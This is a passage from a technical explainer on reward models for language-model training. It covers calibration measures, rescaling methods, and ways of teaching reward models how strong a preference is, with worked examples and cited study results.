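Vote shares alone can't show which combinations of views people hold because, as Halpern and colleagues note, infinitely many populations can produce the same shares. Developers can learn more by recording which choices came from the same person. According to the social-choice survey, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the population's mix of preferences, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on a response's features. With only one comparison per annotator, general indifference looks the same as an even split between strong opposing views.

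## Are the probabilities that a reward model implies accurate?

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities it implies match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, among pairs where the score gap implies a 90% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, that response should win about 90% of the time. The model is overconfident if it wins less often than that and underconfident if it wins more often.

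Training with the Bradley-Terry loss encourages accurate probabilities, but the size of the score gaps also depends on how long training lasts and how well the model handles new text. Developers therefore have to check the probabilities on comparisons that weren't used in training.

### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

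$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a reward model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, an error of 10 points. It makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 64 right, an error of 4 points. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 7 points, or 0.07. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the errors don't cancel because the formula uses their absolute values.

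Some of the error can be due to chance. In a bin of 100 pairs predicted at 90%, even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would differ from 90% by about 2.4 percentage points on average. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the result also depends on the choice of bins. They treat an error above about 0.1 on pairs as high.

If researchers recorded only the predicted probability of the labelled winner, the outcome would be a win every time, and any prediction below 100% would look underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair in both directions, so a 90% prediction for A over B also counts as a 10% prediction for B over A.

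A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a reward model useful. A model that gets 75% of pairs right and assigns each choice a probability of 75% has an ECE of zero, but its probabilities can't separate easy pairs from hard ones.

### Annotators' choices or correct answers?

Researchers can compare the probabilities a reward model implies with how often annotators choose a response, or with a benchmark's labels, which mark one response in each pair as correct. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

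Suppose 75% of annotators choose the correct answer on one kind of pair, because the error in the other answer is easy to miss. A reward model that fits their choices has a score gap of 1.10 and predicts 75%. Its calibration error is zero on new choices by the same annotators. On a benchmark labeled by correctness, the higher-scoring answer is right every time, so the model looks underconfident by 25 points. The model looks overconfident if a familiar format leads 65% of annotators to choose an answer with a dangerous dose, because it then predicts 65% for the wrong answer.

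| Kind of pair | Annotators choosing the higher-scoring answer | Prediction | Higher-scoring answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that some annotators miss | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Dangerous dose in a familiar format | 65% | 65% | 0% |

A reward model trained on noisy choices should look underconfident when tested against clean labels, as long as most annotators are usually right. If its probabilities match the clean labels exactly, they probably overstate how much annotators agree.

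A reward model's probabilities can match annotators' choices on average but be wrong for individual pairs. If annotators are unanimous on half the pairs in a bin and split 60–40 on the other half, a model that predicts 80% for every pair has no calibration error. Similar errors may be common, because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on. Detecting these errors requires several votes per pair.

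### Anthropic's measurements in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of reward models that Anthropic trained on conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots. In some conversations, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. The researchers plotted the reward models' accuracy in predicting these choices against the score gap and compared it with the sigmoid.

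Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right somewhat more often than their score gaps implied. The researchers concluded that a rise in a policy's score should predict how often people prefer its responses, if those people resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range tested.

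Scores became less reliable above that range. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the models to train a policy. The two models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Its score gaps then overstated the policy's improvement, at least relative to the other model's scores.

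Bai and colleagues also tested a reward model on pairs written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored the better response higher in 86% of them, but in three it gave a high probability to the worse response. In each of those three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one gave a thorough but misleading answer. The model's good calibration on its training data, which contained only responses from language models, did not carry over to these pairs, which people had written.

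### Tests on benchmark labels

More recent studies mostly use benchmarks with known winners. In one experiment, RewardUQ trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI, and tested them on RewardBench. Models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters both had calibration errors below 0.1. Most of the smaller model's predictions were close to 50%, and it was slightly overconfident when they were further from 50%. The paper suggests that larger models gained little on its combined measure of accuracy and uncertainty because they were more overconfident.

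Overconfidence on clean labels is a worse sign than underconfidence, because noise in the training labels can't explain it in the same way. The errors below 0.1 may be lower than usual, since *RewardUQ* selected training settings partly for good calibration.

#### Choosing the best of four responses

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues published a study of reward models on RewardBench 2, in which most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones. They included every model on the benchmark's leaderboard that was trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, but left out the Ties category, where a prompt can have several correct answers. For each prompt, they turned the four scores into probabilities of being the best response, using the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, in which each probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the score. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities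 of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The researchers pooled the predictions for all responses, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and compared the predicted probabilities in each bin with the share of its responses that were correct.

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings differed enough that one can't replace the other. The link was strongest for safety and for Focus, a category that tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in safety and Focus, while a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so confidence indicates correctness less reliably there.

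These are correlations between an overall calibration ranking and accuracy in each category. They don't show that a model's probabilities are less accurate for mathematics than for safety. Showing that would require measuring calibration error separately for each category.

The paper's appendix also prints the formula without the exponentials, which would turn the scores above into "probabilities" of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. This may only be a notation error, because the paper says elsewhere that models often output logarithmic scores. But if the calculation left out the exponentials too, the results don't describe the probabilities that Bradley-Terry training produces.

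In any case, the results wouldn't show whether pairwise probabilities are accurate, because a model's probabilities for the best response can be accurate while its probabilities for pairs are wrong. Thies and colleagues give examples of this and of the reverse.

### Rescaling the gaps after training

If a reward model is overconfident everywhere, developers can shrink its gaps without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same positive number $T$:

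$$P = \sigma(\Delta / T)$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on comparisons they kept out of training. In the example of 100 pairs predicted at 90%, the score gap is 2.20. Since only 80 predictions were right, the gap should have been 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. Dividing by a temperature of 2.20 / 1.39, or about 1.58, corrects it. If the model were underconfident, $T$ would be below 1 and the gaps would grow.

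Platt scaling also adds a constant, so the probability becomes $\sigma(a\Delta + b)$. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a curve made of flat steps and assumes only that they never go down as the score rises (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025).

The scale of a reward model's scores is partly an accident of training, and temperature scaling corrects it by dividing every score by the same positive number. This never changes which response scores higher, so every wrong ranking stays wrong. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, in which language models decide whether content is harmful. A single temperature reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the rates of false alarms and missed cases stayed the same.

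A single temperature also can't correct miscalibration that varies by topic. Suppose a reward model is 80% confident in its choice on every pair in two equally large sets, one of coding pairs and one of chat pairs. It gets 65% of the coding pairs right and 95% of the chat pairs. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its overall calibration error is zero and the best temperature is 1, even though the model is overconfident about code and underconfident about chat.

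Such differences occur in practice. *BALAR* (2026) describes a language model system that asks questions before it answers. Its fitted temperatures were all above 1 on a set of medical cases and all below 1 on another reasoning task. Developers can fit a separate temperature for each kind of task if they have enough labelled examples. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits one for each type of question, but notes that the correction still fails when the model is overconfident on questions from one source and underconfident on questions of the same type from another.

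### Reward models that predict a rating

Some reward models learn from ordered categories instead of pairs. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained one on about 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations. A language model read each user's reaction and sorted it into one of four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model, WildReward, predicts the probability that a response's level $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

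$$r = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. Scores run from 1 to 4, so the gap between two scores can't exceed 3, and the training doesn't make that gap equal to the log-odds of a preference. The researchers therefore applied Platt scaling. They fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of the pairs in RM-Bench Normal, part of a benchmark with known winners, and tested the result on the other half. The calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

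Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the test shows that the correction works on similar pairs, but not that the same $a$ and $b$ would work for other prompts or for a policy whose responses have changed. A low error after rescaling is also fairly easy to get, because a model that used its average accuracy on the benchmark as the probability for every pair would have almost no error.

The better evidence is that accuracy rose with the gap. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half the total, accuracy was 87%. Accuracy on all pairs was 77% for the smaller version of WildReward and 78% for the larger, so it must have been around 70% or slightly lower on the pairs with smaller gaps. Rescaling was necessary because a gap of 0.2, taken as log-odds, would imply a probability of only 55%.

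#### Predicting a whole distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9, taken from a language model's next-token probabilities for those digits. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B.

For example, suppose response A has a 60% chance of being rated 7 and a 40% chance of being rated 5, while response B is equally likely to be rated 6 or 4. A 7 beats both of B's possible ratings and a 5 beats only the 4, so A beats B with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Training on ordinary comparisons raises the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. In a second version, the researchers also labelled responses as bad, normal or good, and trained the model to put their ratings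 in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively.

They measured calibration on RewardBench responses:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B before this training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Trained with quality labels as well | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The researchers grouped the ratings into the three quality levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The 5.2% describes how well the model predicts whether a response is bad, normal or good, so it can't be compared with WildReward's 2.76%, which describes choices between two responses. The test also favours the second version, because that version was trained on the same three levels.

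### Judges that choose between two words

A language model can also compare two responses directly. It reads the prompt and both responses, then outputs "A" or "B" as its verdict. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" show how strongly it favours one verdict, but it doesn't score each response separately.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, measure confidence as the absolute difference between the words' log-probabilities:

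$$c = \big|\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})\big|$$

If A has a probability of 88% and B has 12%, $c$ is about 2. When no other word has any probability, $c$ is the log-odds of the verdict, so it is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry score gap. On three comparison datasets covering general chat, code and mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model was right more often when $c$ was larger.

CAMEL uses this to decide when a comparison needs more work. If $c$ is at least 5, it keeps the first verdict. Otherwise it writes a short reconsideration of the two responses and gives a second verdict, which may differ from the first. Zhu and colleagues tested it with the threshold of 5, without any second verdicts, and with a second verdict every time:

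| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Second verdict when $c$ is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Second verdict every time | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

Reconsidering only the less certain cases produced most of the improvement with less generated text. This shows that $c$ sorts comparisons well by difficulty, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. A threshold of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, but Zhu and colleagues don't report whether verdicts at that level are right 99.3% of the time. $c$ also fell during training while the accuracy of first verdicts rose, so a given value probably corresponded to a different accuracy after training.

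A reward model's score gaps add up across three responses, so the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The gaps implied by a judge's verdicts don't have to add up this way, because the judge compares each pair separately. Its verdict may also depend on which response comes first.

### Does good calibration reveal preference strength?

If a reward model is well calibrated on annotators' choices, a score gap of 2.2 means there is a 90% chance that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring response. Calibration also puts different reward models on a common scale. Before rescaling, a gap of 2 in one model may correspond to the same win rate as a gap of 4 in another.

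Even a perfectly calibrated reward model doesn't measure how strong a preference is. In the earlier example of the spelling mistake and the hidden dosing mistake, it would still give the spelling correction the larger score gap. Temperature scaling wouldn't change which gap is larger, because it divides both by the same number.

If annotators found all the pairs equally easy to judge, accurate probabilities would give score gaps of the right relative size. A calibration test uses only the annotators' choices, so it can't show whether the pairs were equally easy to judge.

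Testing against correct answers has a similar limit. A 95% chance that a response is correct doesn't measure how much harm the other response would do. The calibration error also weights every pair equally. If 10 pairs out of 1,000 include an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and the reward model gives that answer a 90% chance of being correct each time, those pairs add at most 0.9 percentage points to the error.

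## Can a reward model be taught how strong a preference is?

Annotators can say which response they prefer and how much better it is. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, annotators chose a response and then marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". These grades could show the strength of a preference, which a choice alone does not. But Lambert reports that no method for using them has become standard.

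### Margins, weights and soft labels

The Llama 2 developers subtracted a margin from the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

The margin $m$ depends on the grade. The developers tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and larger ones of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a margin of 3, the gradient on two equal scores is 0.95 instead of 0.5, and it doesn't fall to 0.5 until the gap between the scores reaches 3. The loss assumes that each grade is worth a fixed number of points, which the developer picks in advance. It doesn't limit how large the gap can grow, so training on even a "slightly better" label keeps widening a gap that is already large.

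Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The multiplier $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair has the same effect as three copies of it in the data. This scaled loss assumes that stronger preferences deserve more influence, but not that they need a score gap of any particular size.

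Developers can also use soft labels that take the probability $p$ from one person's grade instead of a vote share. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four grades. The loss is lowest when the corresponding score gaps are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so a weak preference gets a small target that training won't exceed.

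The probability's meaning depends on how developers choose it. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Assuming that annotators' answers are right on average, they prove that graded labels have the same average loss as plain choices for any set of scores, but leave the model less room to fit noise. These grades help a reward model learn the usual scores from less data. They don't show how strong a preference is, because an annotator who follows the instruction should give a trivial spelling correction the highest grade if nearly everyone would prefer it.

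Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use the difference in quality ratings instead. If one response is rated $q$ points above the other, the target probability is $\sigma(\gamma q)$, where $\gamma$ is a number they tuned for accuracy. With $\gamma = 1/3$, a difference of 9 points gives a target of 95% and a difference of 3 points gives 73%. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\gamma q$, so the best gap is proportional to the difference in ratings and reflects how strong the preference is, provided the ratings do.

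#### The spelling and dosing mistakes again

Suppose 99 of 100 judges call the correctly spelled answer slightly better and one calls the misspelled answer slightly better. In the pair with the hidden dosing mistake, the 20 judges who notice it call the safe answer much better. The other 80 see no difference but have to choose, so they split evenly and call their pick slightly better. In a third pair, where the dosing mistake is obvious, 99 judges call the safe answer much better and one calls the dangerous answer slightly better.

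The table gives the best-fitting score gaps when the margins and weights are 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", and the soft labels are 0.95 and 0.75.

| Loss | Spelling mistake | Hidden dosing mistake | Obvious dosing mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.60 | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| Margin | 5.59 | 1.15 | 7.59 |
| Scaled | 4.60 | 0.92 | 5.69 |
| Soft labels | 1.07 | 0.36 | 2.81 |

All three graded losses give the obvious dosing mistake a larger score gap than the spelling mistake, which the plain loss can't do when judges agree equally about both. For the scaled loss, this depends entirely on the one dissenting judge's rating. If that judge had called the other response "much better", the weights would cancel and the gap would be 4.60 again.

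The hidden dosing mistake still has the smallest gap in every row, because four in five judges didn't notice it, so their grades can't reflect it. The improvement on the obvious mistake also means that the gaps no longer generally give the probability of a choice. With soft labels, for example, the spelling gap implies that 75% of judges will prefer the correct spelling, but 99% do.

### Do grades make reward models more accurate?

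The gains in the Llama 2 experiments were small. On new helpfulness comparisons, accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. Most of the improvement was on pairs that annotators had graded "significantly better", where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and the developers warned that this could disrupt policy training. The Llama 3 developers dropped the margin, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

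Wang and colleagues compared the losses on their own dataset, in which three to five people usually judged each pair. They trained reward models on 6,766 pairs, starting from a 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench. In a second set of runs, they started from a model they had already trained to predict ratings.

| Loss | What it assumes about the grade | Accuracy, starting from a language model | Accuracy, starting from a rating model |
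|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Only the direction matters | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | Each grade requires a fixed extra gap | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | Higher grades deserve more weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss did best in both columns, but its lead of about one point is small on a test of 2,985 pairs, where each figure has a standard error of roughly half a point. The gain was also uneven across categories. Without the rating model, the scaled loss raised accuracy on difficult chat pairs from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%.

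The loss that performs best varies from one study to another. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, the margin loss averaged 80.2% on RewardBench and the scaled loss 75.7%. With another base model of similar size, the scaled loss averaged 80.0% and the margin loss 74.9%. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes reward models trained on about 80,000 selected comparisons, found that the plain Bradley-Terry loss gave the best overall balance among the loss functions tested. The choice of loss seems to matter less than the data and the base model.

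A margin can also raise accuracy when annotators don't report how strong their preferences are. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters. They set each pair's margin by how much more probable the chosen response's text was than the rejected one's under the model, and reported a 13% improvement over the plain loss in ranking responses. Their margin measures the model's confidence, so a gain from a margin is not in itself evidence that the model has learned how strongly people prefer one response to another.

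#### Training on ratings instead of choices

A reward model can learn directly from ratings. Training reduces the squared difference between the number the model outputs for each response and the annotator's rating. Researchers had found it hard to compare this with training on choices, because public datasets contained either ratings or choices. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses, including a score from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, then choose one and grade how strongly they preferred it.

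On RewardBench, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. Of the models trained only on choices, the best used the scaled loss and scored 92.7%, while the one with the plain loss scored 91.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data hardly matters as long as the loss uses the preference strength that annotators recorded. Training on ratings and then on choices raised the score to 93.7%, and further adjusting the weights raised it to 94.1%.

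The two kinds of label contained mostly the same information. The graded preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90, and in 93% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. But ratings missed small differences. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response. This helps explain why the combination worked best.

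The rating model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, so a gap of 2 means two points on the annotators' scale. The best model trained on choices gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.65, but these scores have no such unit. The rating scale is also an imperfect measure of preference strength, because the step from 0 to 1 may matter much more to a reader than the step from 3 to 4.

RewardBench accuracy can't settle which model measures strength better. It counts whether the correct response scored higher and ignores by how much.

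### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers set margins, weights and soft labels by guesswork. They use ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, to learn what each grade means from the data. Their model assumes that an annotator perceives the score gap $\Delta$ with a random error and picks a grade according to which thresholds the perceived gap passes. With three grades in each direction and a middle category for no difference, the probability of "slightly better" is

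$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta)$$

where $\zeta_1$ is the threshold between "no difference" and "slightly better", and $\zeta_2$ the one between "slightly better" and "better". A third threshold marks the start of "much better". In the version that did best, the thresholds for preferring the other response are the same numbers with a minus sign. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together so that the recorded grades become as probable as possible.

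Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. For a pair with a score gap of 2, the model gives these probabilities:

| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much better | 27% |
| Better | 35% |
| Slightly better | 20% |
| No difference | 11% |
| Other response preferred | 8% |

Unlike a margin, this loss can reduce a gap that is too large. A "slightly better" label fits best when the gap is halfway between the label's two thresholds, which is 1.0 here, so training reduces any larger gap. The highest grade has no upper threshold, so its gap could still grow without limit. To prevent this, Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds, which also keeps the scores in a stable range.

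A single score gap still can't represent both the strength of a preference and its certainty. If annotators nearly always call a spelling correction slightly better, the best gap in this example is close to 1.0. That gap is a sensible measure of strength, but it implies only a 62% chance that an annotator will prefer the corrected answer. The model applies the same amount of error to every pair, so it can't represent a small difference that everyone sees.

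#### Predicting the grade of new pairs

To test whether their model had learned preference strength, Afsharrad and colleagues had it predict the grades of 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. For comparison, they froze the weights of reward models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, then fitted thresholds to those models' score gaps.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
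| Thresholds learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Best model with thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |

In the full dataset, about 22% of pairs have an overall grade of zero, and in another 33% one response is graded "slightly better". Always predicting "no difference" would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The model with learned thresholds beats this guess by a useful margin. The best of the other models does worse than the guess, so that model is a weak baseline.

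Its weakness probably comes from fitting the thresholds to score gaps on the reward models' training pairs, where the gaps are likely to be larger than on new pairs. The margin model with fitted thresholds got 29.2% of grades exactly right on the training pairs but only 16.1% on new ones. Fitting the thresholds on pairs kept out of training would have made the comparison fairer. The paper also reports that its model reached about 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one level, but those figures come from validation pairs in a different dataset, HelpSteer3.

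The method's effect on ordinary accuracy was mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of two datasets, and ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in three of the six cases on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench.

Another of their experiments suggests that accuracy depends little on the exact grade. They moved every training label one level up or down at random, so that "better" became "much better" or "slightly better". Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. They reasonably present this as robustness to annotators' errors. It also means that the reward model did not need the fine distinctions between grades, at least for ranking, as long as the labels were still roughly right about direction and strength. Replacing half the labels with random grades lowered accuracy to 75.7%.

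### Misranking size

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their ordinal model makes smaller mistakes. When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the misranking size is how much the wrong response outscores the right one. They call this "error severity", but it doesn't measure how serious the response's mistake is for a reader. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors with a mean misranking size of 3.827. The ordinal model made 282 errors, and its mean was 87% lower, at 0.501. The largest misranking was about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one.

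The fall in the number of errors is a real improvement, because the count doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The fall in their mean size is much harder to interpret. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its mean misranking size to 0.50 without correcting any rankings. The two models' scores were likely to end up on different scales, because a penalty kept the ordinal model's scores small, while the plain loss rewards ever larger gaps.

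A fair test would divide each model's misranking size by its own typical gap. The invented numbers below show how the whole reduction could disappear:

| Model | Mean misranking size | Typical gap (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.827 | 12.0 | 0.32 |
| Ordinal | 0.501 | 1.6 | 0.31 |

Afsharrad and colleagues don't make this adjustment, but they do show typical scores for ordinal models trained on HelpSteer3. On new pairs, chosen responses scored between about 0 and 2 and rejected ones between about −1 and −2, so a typical gap was probably around 2 or 3. If the model trained on HelpSteer2 was similar, a misranking of 0.5 was roughly a fifth of its typical gap. The plain model would need a typical gap of about 19 to have the same ratio. If its typical gap was smaller than that, its mistakes were proportionally larger than the ordinal model's.

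The raw figure does reveal one problem with the plain model. Its score gaps are supposed to be log-odds, so a gap of 3.8 in favour of the wrong response implies 98% confidence in that response. If the model often makes errors with this much confidence, it may be overconfident, but temperature scaling could reduce that without graded labels.

### Inferring strength from response times and agreement

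Asking annotators to grade the strength of their preferences takes extra effort, but the data may already contain some signals of it. People often decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and annotators are more likely to agree on a pair when the difference is large. However, these signals also depend on other things. For example, a slow reader may take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader takes over a hard one.

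*ResponseRank* describes a method that uses only the order of these signals, and only among similar comparisons:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, for example from the shortest response time to the longest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
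4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps follow the ranking, using the Plackett-Luce model with gaps in place of scores.

For a group with a strong preference and a weak one, whose score gaps are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator is $e^0$, from the imaginary comparison. It lowers the ranking's probability when a gap is negative, so the model also has to get the direction of each preference right. With gaps of 3 for the strong preference and 1 for the weak one, the ranking has a probability of 62%. Swapping the gaps reduces this to 11% but leaves the plain loss unchanged.

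When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to $e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta}+1)$, which is $\sigma(\Delta)$, the plain Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

#### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

The paper also introduces a measure called the Pearson Distance Correlation. Take many random pairs of items, and for each pair calculate the absolute difference between their true values and the absolute difference between their scores. The measure is the correlation between these two lists:

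$$\rho = \text{Corr}\big(\,|u(x)-u(x')|,\ |\hat u(x)-\hat u(x')|\,\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true value and $\hat u$ is the learned score. A result of 1 means the differences in score are exactly proportional to the differences in true value, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about the size of those true differences.

Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 3, so the distances between them are 1, 2 and 3. Scores of 0, 2 and 6 double every distance, so the correlation between the true distances and the score distances is 1. Scores of 0, 2 and 3 put the responses in the same order, but the distances are now 2, 1 and 3, and the correlation is only 0.5. Changing the unit of the scores doesn't affect this correlation, though it does affect the comparison of misranking sizes. Reversing the order doesn't affect it either. Scores of 0, −1 and −3 rank every pair wrongly and still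 give a correlation of 1, so researchers need to report accuracy as well.

Its main limitation is that it requires the true values, which nobody has for chatbot answers. Researchers can calculate it exactly only in simulations.

#### What the experiments found

In one set of simulations, the researchers generated items with known values and simulated people's choices and response times in three ways. They multiplied the times in each group by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. ResponseRank matched the plain loss with 61% to 83% as much data, and it recovered the distances between values better. Performance dropped when the researchers shuffled the response times, so the times were informative. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking time to strength did worse than the plain loss because the formula didn't allow for differences in speed between groups.

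Response times from real annotators didn't help. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, repeating each experiment with 30 random seeds, and the model that used response times performed poorly on RewardBench 2. MultiPref's annotators also had to record grades and reasons, which probably obscured how long they spent on the choice itself. Difficult texts could pose a deeper problem. An annotator who takes two minutes to check a dose and finds it dangerous may have a very strong preference, but the long response time would rank that preference among the weakest.

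Agreement between annotators worked best, improving RewardBench 2 accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss. It also matched the plain loss's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. But a ranking by agreement would still put the spelling mistake above the hidden dosing mistake. The improvement shows that the number of annotators who agree is useful to a reward model, but not that the model's score gaps have come closer to preference strength.

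Using the annotators' own grades, "slightly" or "clearly" better, improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This is partly because a ranking needs comparisons with different grades, and most of an annotator's labels could have the same grade. The ranking loss also had some effect of its own, since even with random rankings it did better than the plain loss on new MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2.

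The researchers also tested whether using preference strength improves the policy, on tasks with three simulated robots and a simulated car merging onto a motorway. They gave the method 5,000 comparisons per task and used the true difference in reward as the strength signal. The method generally produced more accurate reward models and better policies than the plain loss. However, they did only five runs per setting, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The test was also an easy case, because no human annotator could supply such an exact signal.

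### Is stated strength reliable?

Annotators agree only moderately about how strong a preference is. In HelpSteer2, labels combining direction and strength had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with an average label near zero.

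The higher agreement values reflect cleaner training data, but they don't show that people judge strength consistently, because selecting labels that agree is bound to raise agreement. If four annotators call a response slightly better, better, much better and much worse, the procedure discards the last label. This removes mistakes such as pressing the wrong button, but it can also do harm by removing the label of the only annotator who noticed a dangerous mistake in the response.

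Grades carry some information about how predictable a choice is. A Llama 2 reward model trained without a margin agreed with annotators on 79% of the pairs they graded "significantly better", 67% of those graded "better", 60% for "slightly better" and 55% for the lowest grade. *Llama 2* also reports that annotators agreed with each other more often when the responses were more distinct. People therefore tend to be more consistent on ordinary pairs when they report a stronger preference, so the plain loss already picks up some of the information in the grades.

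The wording of the grades may explain part of this pattern. Llama 2's lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", covers both small differences and low confidence, and both get a margin of zero. Developers could separate the two by asking annotators one question about how much better the response is and another about how sure they are, although the answers would still not reveal mistakes the annotators hadn't noticed.

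## When does the size of a score matter, and when only the order?

Picking the best of several responses requires only the order of their scores, as Sun and colleagues argue. Training a policy to raise its average score also depends on how far apart the scores are, so two reward models that rank every pair the same way can produce different policies.

### Picking the best of several responses

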